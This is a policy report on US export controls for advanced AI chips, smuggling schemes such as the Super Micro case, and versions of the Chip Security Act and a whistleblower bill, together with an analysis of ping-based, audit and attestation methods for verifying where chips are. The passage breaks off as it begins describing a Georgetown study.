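# The US Chip Security Act and Related Bills to Track Exported AI Chips

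## US export controls on AI chips and how chips are smuggled

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that advanced AI chips sold abroad stay where their sellers were licensed to send them. A related bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report violations. Both bills respond to the large but uncertain number of restricted AI chips that reach China despite US export controls.

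### Which chips need a licence

The chips at issue are data-centre processors, mostly Nvidia's, that companies use to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses controlled exports and enforces the rules, sorts goods into numbered classes. Advanced AI chips belong mainly to class 3A090, and computers containing them to class 4A090. The main measure is "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000.

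A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, with a named buyer and a stated use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, which send an item out of the United States; reexports, which send it from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change its user or use without moving it across a border. Shipping a server from California to Malaysia is an export. Sending it on to Shenzhen is a reexport, which can break US law even if no American firm is involved.

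The controls depend on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. BIS puts China in Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of May 31, 2026, in which BIS confirmed that its licence requirements for advanced chips cover subsidiaries of companies from those countries wherever they operate, such as a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia.

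### What may lawfully go to China

The US has both tightened and loosened its limits on AI chip sales to China. BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits. The US government lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. On December 8, 2025, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra, President Trump announced that companies could sell the much stronger H200, and AMD's comparable MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government.

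The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS now reviews license applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily, and the MI325X qualifies narrowly with a score of about 20,900. The seller must certify, among other things, that American customers will face no delays and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample before export.

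Faster chips remain under a "presumption of denial", which means that BIS denies license applications by default. Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed both limits, so they ordinarily cannot be exported to China legally. The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States, so an application to reexport an H200 from Singapore to China still faces the presumption of denial.

BIS has approved many more sales than had been completed by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips under US licenses, most of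 which had to stay outside mainland China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the totals on November 19, 2026, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had sought to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000, though the approvals do not show how many chips arrived. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to route some sales through possible smuggling fronts. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

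On the same day as the committee's release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules for other countries. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with a US-headquartered parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. Previously, a sale to a Singaporean or Malaysian firm without a Chinese parent did not ordinarily need a licence.

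The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies use over the internet without possessing them, which is separate from smuggling the hardware itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, the capacity of roughly 760 H200s.

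### How a lawful sale turns into smuggling

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that its licence or the export rules do not allow. It usually begins with a sale that looks ordinary. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, models two routes. In the smaller one, smugglers set up shell companies in third countries, buy modest quantities of chips from resellers and ship them on. In the larger one, a real cloud-computing business buys in bulk from server makers or chip companies, keeps some of the machines and sends the rest to China. Sellers told journalists that shipments were disguised in simple ways, such as being labelled as tea or toys. Inside China, the chips are traded fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid selling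 them.

A case against three people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, gives an unusually detailed account of the larger kind of smuggling scheme. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the indictment, which became public in March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

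Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a firm in Southeast Asia, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, then shipped them to Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The manufacturer's compliance staff received false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

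Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of what Company-1 ordered in the scheme ended up there, but gives no total. Press accounts such as *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) attach the $2.5 billion figure, which is the value of Company-1's purchases, to the scheme as a whole.

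Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Liaw denies them, and Chang was a fugitive when the indictment became public.

### Why paperwork and inspections miss it

Export paperwork records what the parties declare at the time of sale. If the buyer exists, has a warehouse and signs the right forms, the documents look the same whether the servers stay or leave. A physical inspection should show whether the servers are still there, but the Super Micro indictment alleges that the conspirators prepared for one by filling storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They placed some in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and later reused some of those for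 a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas.

Smugglers had used this trick before. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told the House science committee in written testimony that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. He cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information. Inspectors can verify very little if they only count boxes and read labels on a date the buyer knows in advance.

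BIS also cannot inspect often. In mid-2025, CNAS put the bureau's total budget at $191 million and its export enforcement budget at about $55 million, which had shrunk in real terms while the bureau's duties grew. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. Enforcement sometimes works, but slowly. BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment appeared, but the firm had bought billions of dollars' worth of servers by the time the scheme ended.

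### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a count. The available evidence consists of criminal cases, journalism and statistical estimates built on the two.

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made an early official attempt to link chip smuggling to a particular AI developer. In a report on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had drawn wide attention that January, the committee said that the company reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that US rules barred from China. The number is limited evidence of smuggling because it came from outside reporting, and estimates of DeepSeek's stock included H800 and H20 chips, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until the rules changed.

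CNAS made the first detailed public estimate, which was that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. A newer estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, covers smuggling through the end of 2025. It gives its main result in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing capacity as the smuggled chips. Its median is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

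| Estimate | Period | Chips: median (90% range) | H100-equivalents: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The table gives the figures as Epoch AI tabulates them. ChinaTalk is a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

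Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total in two ways. It first added up publicly alleged diversions, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted down for false or overstated allegations and up for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

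The export-side figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each detected chip represents ten smuggled chips if the rate is 10%, but only 1.25 if it is 80%. No direct evidence shows which rate is closer to the truth.

Two cases also dominate the list of allegations. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI allowed for this by assuming that between half and all of Company-1's $2.5 billion in servers went to China. The only entry for which it cites a plea deal, Hao Global, involves 1,776 H100s, which suggests that much of the headline figure of 660,000 is inference. That figure could still be right, since successful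 smuggling leaves no court record. The evidence seems to support the claim that smuggling is large-scale, but it doesn't establish how large.

BIS has recently cleared 879,000 chips for export to China, nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025. Legal supply on that scale could shrink the black market for H200s. It would have less effect on the smuggling of Blackwell chips, which remain barred from export to China and which Epoch AI estimates made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

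The Megaspeed case shows how little anyone can establish about chips after they are delivered. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but that Nvidia's own check of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 missing processors may have gone to China, or the gap may have an innocent explanation. The matter was still open a year later, when EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats were seeking records on whether officials had mishandled the investigation.

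In 2025, CNAS proposed that exporters and owners notify BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the country, moves between countries or changes hands. Without a requirement like this, BIS may know from a licence or shipping record where a chip was supposed to go, but it seldom knows where the chip is now. The Chip Security Act is meant to get this information from the chips themselves or from checks on their owners, while the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is meant to get it from insiders.

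## What the Chip Security Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would require

The Chip Security Act has gone through several versions, which differ on what a company would have to show about its chips. Congressional leaders plan to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Negotiators had not released the final NDAA text as of December 4, 2026, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that it could come out within days. Until then, the best guide to the final text is an amendment Huizenga drafted for the defense bill in June 2026.

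### The bill as introduced in May 2025

The original House text, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, would have required Commerce to mandate location verification within 180 days of enactment, meaning some way of checking that a chip is where it is supposed to be. Every covered chip would have needed it before being exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Covered chips ("covered integrated circuit products" in the bill) were those in classes 3A090 and 4A090 and in related classes for products of similar performance.

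The bill's term "chip security mechanism" covered any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure, without requiring a particular technology. But companies had to have each chip "outfitted" with mechanisms that verified its location, and a visit from an auditor would probably not meet that requirement.

A company holding an export licence or other authorisation would also have had to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information of any of these events:

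- the chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application;
- the chip had gone to a different user;
- someone had tampered with the chip or tried to, for instance by faking its location.

Commerce then had a year to study whether to require further mechanisms. The study had to cover "workload verification", which checks what kind of computation a chip is running, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would presumably include slowing them down or switching them off. Commerce also had to estimate what it would cost a smuggler to defeat each mechanism at scale. If it judged any of the mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them within another two years.

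Finally, the bill allowed but did not require Commerce to keep a register of the location and current user of every exported covered chip, and to make licence holders supply the information.

### How the text changed

Most of the later changes appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft dated July 15, 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on March 26, 2026, as a substitute amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) followed on June 28.

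The table compares the main duties. Its March column is based on passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post critical of the act.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 NDAA amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement in force | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, after a report to Congress and a proposed rule |
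| What a mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether the chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable | The same, as far as consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Accepted mechanisms | Any that verify location | Audits, ping-based checks and other options | Audits, attestations, ping-based checks or others that Commerce approves |
| Reporting to BIS | Mandatory for licence holders | Mandatory: the final rule "includes" it | Optional: the final rule "may include" it |
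| Further mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate within two more | Study within two years; Commerce "may" require them within two more | Same as March |
| Register of chips and users | Optional | Optional | Optional, but Commerce could demand information from the whole supply chain |

The change in the second row narrows what a licence holder must report. Under the May 2025 bill, a licence holder that learned its servers had moved from Malaysia to Thailand would have had to report it, because Thailand was not the place on the application. Under the June 2026 amendment, it would have to report the move only if Thailand were a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that Commerce has listed. The amendment also drops the requirement to report that servers have reached a user other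 than the one on the application. If a Malaysian data centre sold its servers to a different Malaysian company, other export rules might forbid the sale, but the amendment would not specifically require the seller to report it.

The later reporting duty is tougher in another respect. The 2025 version applied only once a company had credible information that something was wrong. In the March and June versions, the duty applies when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. A chip that stops responding could therefore be reportable. However, the June amendment would let Commerce leave this duty out of its rule.

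### What would count as a check

The June amendment lists three kinds of mechanism. The first is a periodic audit or inventory at the site approved for the chips. The second is an attestation, a formal statement by a company that all its covered chips are accounted for. The third is ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a server at a known position to calculate the farthest the chip could be from that server. Commerce could also accept other methods, or combinations of methods, that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

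Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept attestations from an American cloud company with its own data centre in Germany, but require both pings and audits from a new cloud company in Malaysia. This flexibility seems to have carried over into the NDAA negotiations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, described the draft in November as accepting inspections, attestations or location signals.

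People on both sides have nonetheless described the bill as a mandate for technology on the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main US chip industry group, objected to "blanket mandates" for untested "on-chip mechanisms" in a statement of March 3, 2026 (SIA, 2026). The advocacy group FDD Action told supporters on the eve of the committee meeting that the bill would make chip manufacturers implement "technical security measures" (*Action Alert*, 2026). Both descriptions fit the May 2025 text better than later versions, which would let Commerce rely on audits alone for some buyers.

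The July 2025 draft accepted attestations only from companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. The June 2026 amendment adds any entity that Commerce considers reliable, but the attestation option still requires a US-headquartered company to certify that it or its subsidiaries have continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This wording leaves it unclear how a trusted foreign operator with no American parent could qualify.

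### The waiver and the limits

The May 2025 bill had no waiver. The July draft added one to address the risk that American restrictions would help foreign chipmakers win customers. Commerce would first have to issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. If enough foreign chips were still on the market to undermine the act's goals, Commerce could waive any of the act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.

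The June 2026 version sets more conditions for a waiver. After consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that Commerce's existing export-control powers have not dealt with the problem of competing foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis but would not have to approve the waiver, which could cover every requirement in the amendment.

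The June amendment also contains a list of things that it does not direct Commerce to do:

- require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch, which turns a chip off remotely, or geofencing, which stops it from working outside a permitted area;
- require mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity;
- mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware;
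- cover products not designed or marketed for AI data centres;
- impose duties on companies that only manufacture chips to other firms' designs;
- apply any of the requirements to chips inside the United States.

The July 2025 draft already contained versions of all these limits except the last. The hardware limit has since loosened slightly. The draft ruled out mandating any "hardware-based" location check, while the June wording seems to allow mandating one that uses security hardware already built into the chip.

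A rule of construction in the Chip Security Act stops anyone from reading the section as an instruction to require kill switches. It does not ban them, and another clause preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, therefore overstates the clause when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Still, the July draft did change the May 2025 text by deleting both workload verification and the modification of illicitly acquired chips from the list of subjects that Commerce had to study.

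### Deadlines if the bill became law on December 31, 2026

All the deadlines in the June 2026 amendment run from the day of enactment. If the president signed it on December 31, 2026, the latest dates would be:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose (210 days) | July 29, 2027 |
| Commerce publishes a proposed rule (270 days) | September 27, 2027 |
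| Final rule and first requirement (one year) | December 31, 2027 |
| First study of enhanced mechanisms (two years) | December 31, 2028 |
| Commerce may require enhanced mechanisms (two years after the study) | December 31, 2030 |

Under the May 2025 text, the first requirement would have come by June 29, 2027, and any further mechanisms Commerce found appropriate would have come by the end of 2029. The June amendment does not require Commerce to adopt enhanced mechanisms, so 2030 is the end of the period in which it may adopt them.

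Rehman, who claims no legal experience, considers these deadlines far too long. The worst case, four years, is about as long as the US has had controls on advanced AI chips. The delay also matters because the first requirement is limited to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so a better method developed in 2027 might have to wait for the second stage.

Commerce could act before the deadlines, as Rehman notes, but the first year leaves little time for a new rule of this kind. Commerce would have to consult chip companies, security experts and academics, recommend mechanisms, and work out how the rule applies in countries whose laws keep data within their borders. The deadline for the final rule would then come 95 days after the deadline for the proposed one. Going back to 180 days would probably mean choosing a mechanism with much less testing.

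Rehman's other main criticism is of the word "periodic". Owners can prepare for an inspection if they know the date, so Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The word "periodic" would allow Commerce to require surprise visits in its rule, but nothing obliges it to. The bill also does not specify who would carry out the audits. If the rule allowed advance notice and accepted serial-number stickers as proof, owners could use the replica trick alleged in the Super Micro case.

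The best argument for leaving the choice to Commerce is that nobody has used chip location checks for export enforcement on a large scale. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the technology is brittle and that some forms are easy to fake. If so, a law that required only pings would make enforcement depend on a weak method. In a March 2026 letter, CCIA and other industry associations went further, asking Congress to evaluate the proposed approaches with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's technical standards agency, before passing any requirement. The June amendment partly meets this request by providing for consultation and a report first, but it would still oblige Commerce to require something within the year.

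Commerce would make the best use of this flexibility by combining methods. Auditors could use pings to choose which sites to visit, then make surprise visits to check whether the machines answering the pings were really there. The same wording would also let Commerce choose the cheapest option for nearly everyone. Under the June amendment, the strength of the requirement would depend heavily on Commerce's own recommendations.

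The register is similar. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory, since a record of where chips are would help both current enforcement and any future international agreement on AI. The June version gives Commerce much more power to build one, by letting it demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The 2025 bill's equivalent power applied only to licence holders. A register would let BIS compare a chip's recorded owner and location with what a later audit found. Otherwise, BIS might have to reconstruct that history from companies' files.

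### Rewards for informants

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (Rounds and Warner, 2025) proposed a whistleblower programme at BIS, modelled on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator that pays people who report financial misconduct. After Merrill Lynch paid a $415 million settlement in 2016 for misusing customers' money, the SEC awarded three whistleblowers $83 million. Unless otherwise stated, the details below come from the replacement text offered on the Senate floor on May 20, 2026, Rounds's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026).

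The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act covers violations involving any item under the Export Control Reform Act, including chipmaking machines. To qualify for an award, an informant must volunteer information that is new to Commerce and submit it under penalty of perjury. Informants do not have to be US citizens. They can report anonymously, including through a lawyer, though Commerce may ask for their identity before it pays.

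The act excludes from awards federal employees acting within their duties and people on three US sanctions or export blacklists. The 2025 bill named only one of those lists. Compliance staff and internal auditors generally cannot claim awards for what they learn in those jobs. They can claim in some cases, such as when they have reported the matter internally and 120 days have passed, or when they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation. The act has no general exclusion for people who took part in the violation, although it normally bars awards for information obtained through a crime.

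An award would be between 10% and 30% of the fine the government collects. There is no minimum fine, so a small case can qualify. Awards could also be very large, because BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. A $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million penalty and, if the penalty is paid in full, an award of $20 million to $60 million.

Commerce "may" pay an award, so even an informant who meets every condition has no clear right to one. The replacement text expands the programme's stated purpose to include information that leads the government to seize property, but it still calculates awards only from fines. Someone whose tip led the government to seize servers but not to impose a fine might therefore get nothing.

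Grunewald (2025) notes in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that many smugglers are small resellers in places like Singapore or Malaysia with no U.S. presence. BIS may need a foreign government's help to collect a fine from them, and they may not have the money. The incentive to report violations is much stronger for employees of large companies that do business in the United States, such as server makers, exporters and cloud firms.

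Grunewald also argues that the programme has to be quick, because few people will risk their careers for a reward that may come ten years later. The 2026 replacement text is weaker on this point than the original 2025 bill. Both give Commerce 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, to open an investigation. The 2025 bill then required Commerce to finish the investigation within 180 days, except in particularly complex cases, and to update the informant every 30 days. The 2026 text requires Commerce only to finish within "a reasonable amount of time" and to update the informant every 90 days.

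An Export Compliance Accountability Fund would pay for whistleblower awards and for reviewing reports. It would receive the fines collected in cases that depended on whistleblowers, and anything left after awards could support other export enforcement. Grunewald thinks existing penalties, which have had a median of about $13 million a year since 1996, are enough to start the programme. But the fund would not receive fines from cases that BIS had found by itself, so BIS would have to cover the costs from its already stretched budget until fines came in from the first whistleblower cases.

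The act would also bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing someone for reporting a violation. A worker who suffered retaliation could sue in a US federal court for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. This right would probably help workers in the United States more than workers abroad whose employers have no American assets. Commerce would generally have to keep the informant's identity confidential, though it could share the information with law enforcement agencies, including foreign ones.

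### What informants and location checks can each reveal

The reporting portal would accept tips about goods that are "about to be" exported illegally, while a location check can reveal a diversion only after it has begun. Insiders may also know who ordered the false paperwork, who the real buyer is, or that the servers in a warehouse are replicas. This evidence matters for penalties because a location check doesn't show what the seller knew. Grunewald notes that criminal liability requires a wilful violation and that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence that a company knew what was happening.

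Some violations do not involve moving a chip from its approved site. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly produced enough chip dies for Huawei to build more than a million AI processors, and stopped only after an outside research firm took a Huawei chip apart. Location checks on exported Nvidia servers would not have detected this, but an employee who understood the orders could have reported them much earlier. Grunewald estimates that such an employee might have earned more than $150 million under the proposed whistleblower scheme.

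Location checks could routinely cover every chip that had the necessary software, including chips at companies where nobody is willing to talk or where the few people who know are all profiting. They could also reveal a missing shipment within days, while an informant may wait months or years to come forward. But the Chip Security Act's requirement would apply only to chips that a company exports, reexports or transfers after the rule takes effect. For the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already have reached China, people who took part in the sales or worked with those who did are likely to remain the better source.

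## How a chip's location can be checked, and how reliable the check is

Most of the technical dispute over the Chip Security Act concerns ping-based location verification, which can check a chip remotely as often as anyone wants. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a ping quickly must be nearby.

### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

The check needs a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known position, and a secret cryptographic key stored in the chip. It has four steps:

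1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from the holder of that key and that nobody prepared it in advance.
4. The server multiplies the round-trip time by the signal's speed and halves the result, because the signal made the journey twice.

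The distance to the chip satisfies d ≤ vt/2, where d is the distance, v is the signal speed and t is the round-trip time. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. In practice, light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, which raises the minimum to 26 milliseconds, and network equipment adds further delay.

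A chip's reply can be delayed but cannot travel faster than light, so the chip can seem farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. This helps export enforcement because a smuggler who has moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen would need it to seem close to a server in Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since a delay of 20 milliseconds could mean that the chip is 3,000 km away in China or that it is across town on a congested network. The server can reduce this problem by repeating the test and keeping the shortest time.

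Using several landmark servers narrows the area further, since the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical version, which uses past measurements to find the most likely location for a given set of delays. The extra precision could help near the border of a restricted country, but the result is an estimate rather than a physical limit on where the chip can be.

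A location check that assumes ordinary internet speeds is easier to fool than one based on the speed of light. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an unusually fast connection can make a chip seem to be somewhere else. Suppose the check assumes that signals cover only 100 km per millisecond. It would place a chip that replies in 4 milliseconds within 200 km, although a direct fibre link could deliver the same reply from 400 km away. A fast connection cannot fool a check based on the speed of light, which is probably precise enough for Singapore or Malaysia because mainland China is more than 1,000 km away. It would be much less useful in northern Vietnam, which borders China.

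### Where the check can fail

The server measures the distance to the key, so if someone extracted a chip's key and kept it on another machine in Singapore, the chip could be anywhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this a real risk when an adversary has physical access to the hardware. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Anyone who controlled a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

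Pings also work only when a chip is running and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings therefore cannot track a chip during shipping or storage. If smugglers diverted a server before anyone installed it, the only sign might be that its chips never reported. To notice this, someone would need a list of which chips should have reported and by when.

Chips can also stop responding for innocent reasons, such as breaking, sitting in storage as spares, or running in high-security data centres with no internet connection. The CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* suggests on-site audits for offline data centres. False alarms would be harder to deal with. If Commerce tracked a million chips and only 0.1% of them stopped responding for innocent reasons in a given month, investigators would have a thousand false leads.

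Even a correct location does not identify a chip's user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a server in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would look the same in both cases. BIS's November rule on remote access addresses that problem through licensing.

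### Audits, attestations and satellite positioning

The other methods have different gaps. The table draws mainly on Avellar and Grunewald, except for the rows on attestations and satellite positioning.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | High, mostly for staff and travel | Machines at the site that day, including offline ones | Movements between visits; replicas and false labels |
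| Video inspection | Lower than a visit | Whatever the cameras show | Staged scenes and AI-generated video |
| Return request | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | A random sample of chips | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Attestation | Low | All of a company's chips, on paper | Anything the company conceals or does not know |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver and antenna for each machine or site | Equipped machines that can receive a signal | Faked signals; many indoor machines |
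| Ping | Under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Every connected chip with the software | Chips in transit or offline; stolen keys |

An audit provides the most direct evidence, if the auditors can identify what they are inspecting. Avellar and Grunewald report that one defendant in the Super Micro case posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet, test whether the equipment works, and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. Switching on a sample of chips and using each chip's key to verify its identity would be more reliable but slower. Inspectors would also need to know which chips should be there, but current record-keeping rules do not generally require companies to keep inventory logs.

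Under a proposal for return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already remove chips that fail. Operators at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of a group of 1,056 Nvidia chips each year.

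Random sampling is likely to detect missing chips when many are missing. If a fraction f of a buyer's chips is missing, the chance that n requests to randomly chosen chips will include at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. In the Megaspeed case, about 50,000 of 136,000 reported processors, or 37%, were unaccounted for. Ten requests would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% had been missing, the chance would have been about 10%. The same formula applies to an auditor who picks machines at random, but not to one who sees only the machines the owner picks.

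An attestation is much cheaper, but its value depends on how honest and well informed the company signing it is. A statement from a little-known reseller would be worth much less than the same statement from a large American cloud company, which US authorities could punish if it were false.

Satellite positioning is precise, but it is easier to fake than a timed reply, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for ping-based checks from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Satellite signals are also weak indoors, and most AI servers have no satellite receiver. Commerce probably could not use the June amendment to require one, since the amendment does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware.

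### What the Georgetown study found

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation included satellite positioning, pings, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. CSET judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

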